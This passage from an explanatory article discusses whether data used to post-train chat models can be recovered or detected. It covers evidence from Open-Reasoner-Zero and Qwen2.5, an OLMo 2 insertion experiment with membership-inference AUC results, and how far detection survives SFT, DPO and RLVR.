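The other known dataset belonged to Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, whose developers trained it by RL from the Qwen2.5 7B base model. Among 100,000 generated texts, the researchers found some RL questions reproduced word for word, each followed by reasoning and an answer. This is surprising, because RL rewards the answer and never trains the model to predict the question. They suggest that an update for the answer $A$ can also affect the question $Q$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step that makes the answer more probable changes the question's probability by approximately

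$$\log p_{\theta'}(Q) - \log p_\theta(Q) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(A \mid Q)^\top\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Q)$$

The question becomes more probable if the two gradients point partly in the same direction. Many of the training questions did become more probable during RL, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. But the base model's training data are not public and may already include some of these questions.

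The researchers also prompted Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whose post-training data are undisclosed. In one output, the model filled the user's turn with a long piece of reasoning that began by restating a mathematics problem. This suggests that the model was trained on such reasoning, but that can't be checked without the data.

### What evidence of exposure survives post-training?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, rather than recovering unknown texts. The usual evidence is that the model assigns the text a higher probability than it would have without training on it, but that comparison requires a model that wasn't trained on the text.

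Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built such a comparison for OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage with the chosen documents inserted. The control was the Allen Institute's original run, which otherwise used the same data. They put both models through the official SFT, DPO and RLVR stages with identical data and settings.

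The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the document was new to the model and appeared once. The effect is the inserted document's gain in log-probability per token over the control, minus the same gain for its partner. The AUC is the probability that a random inserted document scores higher than a random held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many inserted documents the test finds when it wrongly flags 1 percent of the held-out ones.

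| Checkpoint | Effect | AUC | Found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8 |
| After SFT | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7 |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8 |
| After RLVR | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7 |

About 89 percent of the average effect remained after post-training, but different documents accounted for it. The correlation between a pair's effect before post-training and its effect after RLVR was only 0.32. Stack Exchange posts became much harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745, while scientific papers became slightly easier to detect.

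Evidence about a collection of documents is much stronger than evidence about a single document. Right after mid-training, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the exposure 80 percent of the time. By the same calculation, about 21 pairs would be enough after RLVR. Both figures assume access to the control, which no outside auditor has. Replacing the control with the public checkpoint from before mid-training raised the first figure from 13 pairs to 87. Without any reference model, the best test had an AUC of 0.566.

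Documents that neither model had trained on also became more probable. Held-out scientific papers gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for such papers, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time. The rise in the probability of the Open-Reasoner-Zero questions likewise needs to be compared with the change for similar questions that the developers left out of training.

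The size of the surviving effect does not indicate when the documents were inserted either. Documents inserted early in mid-training had a peak effect of 0.0843, and 21 percent of it remained at the end. Those inserted late had a peak effect of 0.0217, and 82 percent of it remained. The surviving effect was therefore about 0.018 in both cases. The early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate was higher, but the model then had more time to forget them.

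### Would the data identify the stage?

All the documents in that experiment were added during mid-training, yet they were still detectable in the finished chat model. Evidence that a chat model was trained on a text is therefore not evidence that the text was used in post-training. Barbero and colleagues also found that SFT examples were more likely to be memorised if similar ones appeared in the pretraining or mid-training data.

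The same source often appears in several training stages. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of OLMo 2's training data. Problems from GSM8K appear in both mid-training and RLVR, and conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, appear in both SFT and DPO. The paper also tests 18 membership methods across the stages, the best of which had an average AUC of 0.68. Detection was easiest for mid-training data, which the paper attributes to the large share of curated mathematics in that data rather than to the stage itself.

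Whether a training problem can be identified from the model's output probabilities can depend on the training method. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained Qwen2 7B on 64 mathematics problems, once by SFT on the reference solutions and once by RLVR, with the problems making up a tenth of the prompts. They then used the probability of the reference solutions to try to distinguish these problems from 64 others. The AUC was 0.908 after two passes of SFT but 0.494 after RLVR, no better than guessing. RLVR had made the reference solutions less probable, but by the same amount for both sets of problems.

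RLVR rewards only the final result and has no fixed target response, so the reference solution plays no special role in training. The training did affect the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1 to 17.0 percent on the problems it had trained on and fell from 13.2 to 8.8 percent on the others. If a model assigns unusually high probability to a reference solution, it has probably trained on that solution as text, in SFT or earlier. A problem may still have been an RL prompt even if its reference solution doesn't have unusually high probability.

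*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a prompt was used in RL training by comparing the model with its checkpoint from just before RLVR. The method measures how much more often the model solves the prompt than the checkpoint does and how far its token probabilities have moved, and it reaches an AUC of about 0.8. It works less well on prompts that the checkpoint already solved reliably. For a chat model with several undisclosed stages, the pre-RLVR checkpoint is usually unavailable, and a comparison with the base model would also include changes from SFT and DPO.

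Prompting is more likely to recover only the chosen answers from preference data, because DPO pushes the model away from the rejected ones. The chosen answers alone look just like SFT examples. In the experiments on injected concepts, SFT on the chosen answers did not reproduce the effect of DPO, so even perfect recovery of those answers would have pointed to the wrong training method.

An extracted example may also come from another model's training. If a teacher model reproduces its own training data while writing examples for a student model, the student can learn to reproduce that data too. The text would then be real training data for both models, but it would have been used first in a stage of the teacher's training.

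### What recovered data can add

Substitute data can produce similar scores through a different mechanism. A classifier trained on Wikipedia passages may recognise sports news by team names, while one trained on news articles may rely on how journalists report results. The OLMo 2 model trained on extracted data did better than the original on school mathematics and much worse at following instructions, so the two models did not learn the same things. A researcher would therefore have to look for the mechanism in the new model and intervene on it there.

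Recovered data is mainly useful for such experiments. If a chat model with a known refusal direction often writes harmful requests followed by refusals, a researcher could use SFT to train one copy of its base model on those examples and another on the same number of unrelated ones. If only the first copy develops a similar direction, the examples are enough to produce it in that base model. Repeating the experiment with DPO would require rejected answers, which the researcher would probably have to write or generate. Neither result would show that the developer used the same method, but both would turn a vague suspicion about the data into a testable claim.

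Recovered text can occasionally show that a kind of data was used in training. The evidence is strongest when the chat model reproduces a long, distinctive text from a known dataset, its base model does not, and neither model assigns unusually high probability to similar texts from outside the dataset. In that case, the dataset was probably used after the base model was trained, either directly or through a teacher model. Failing to recover a text is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Even with an ideal control, the standard test in the OLMo 2 experiment missed more than 95 percent of the documents that the model had been trained on once.
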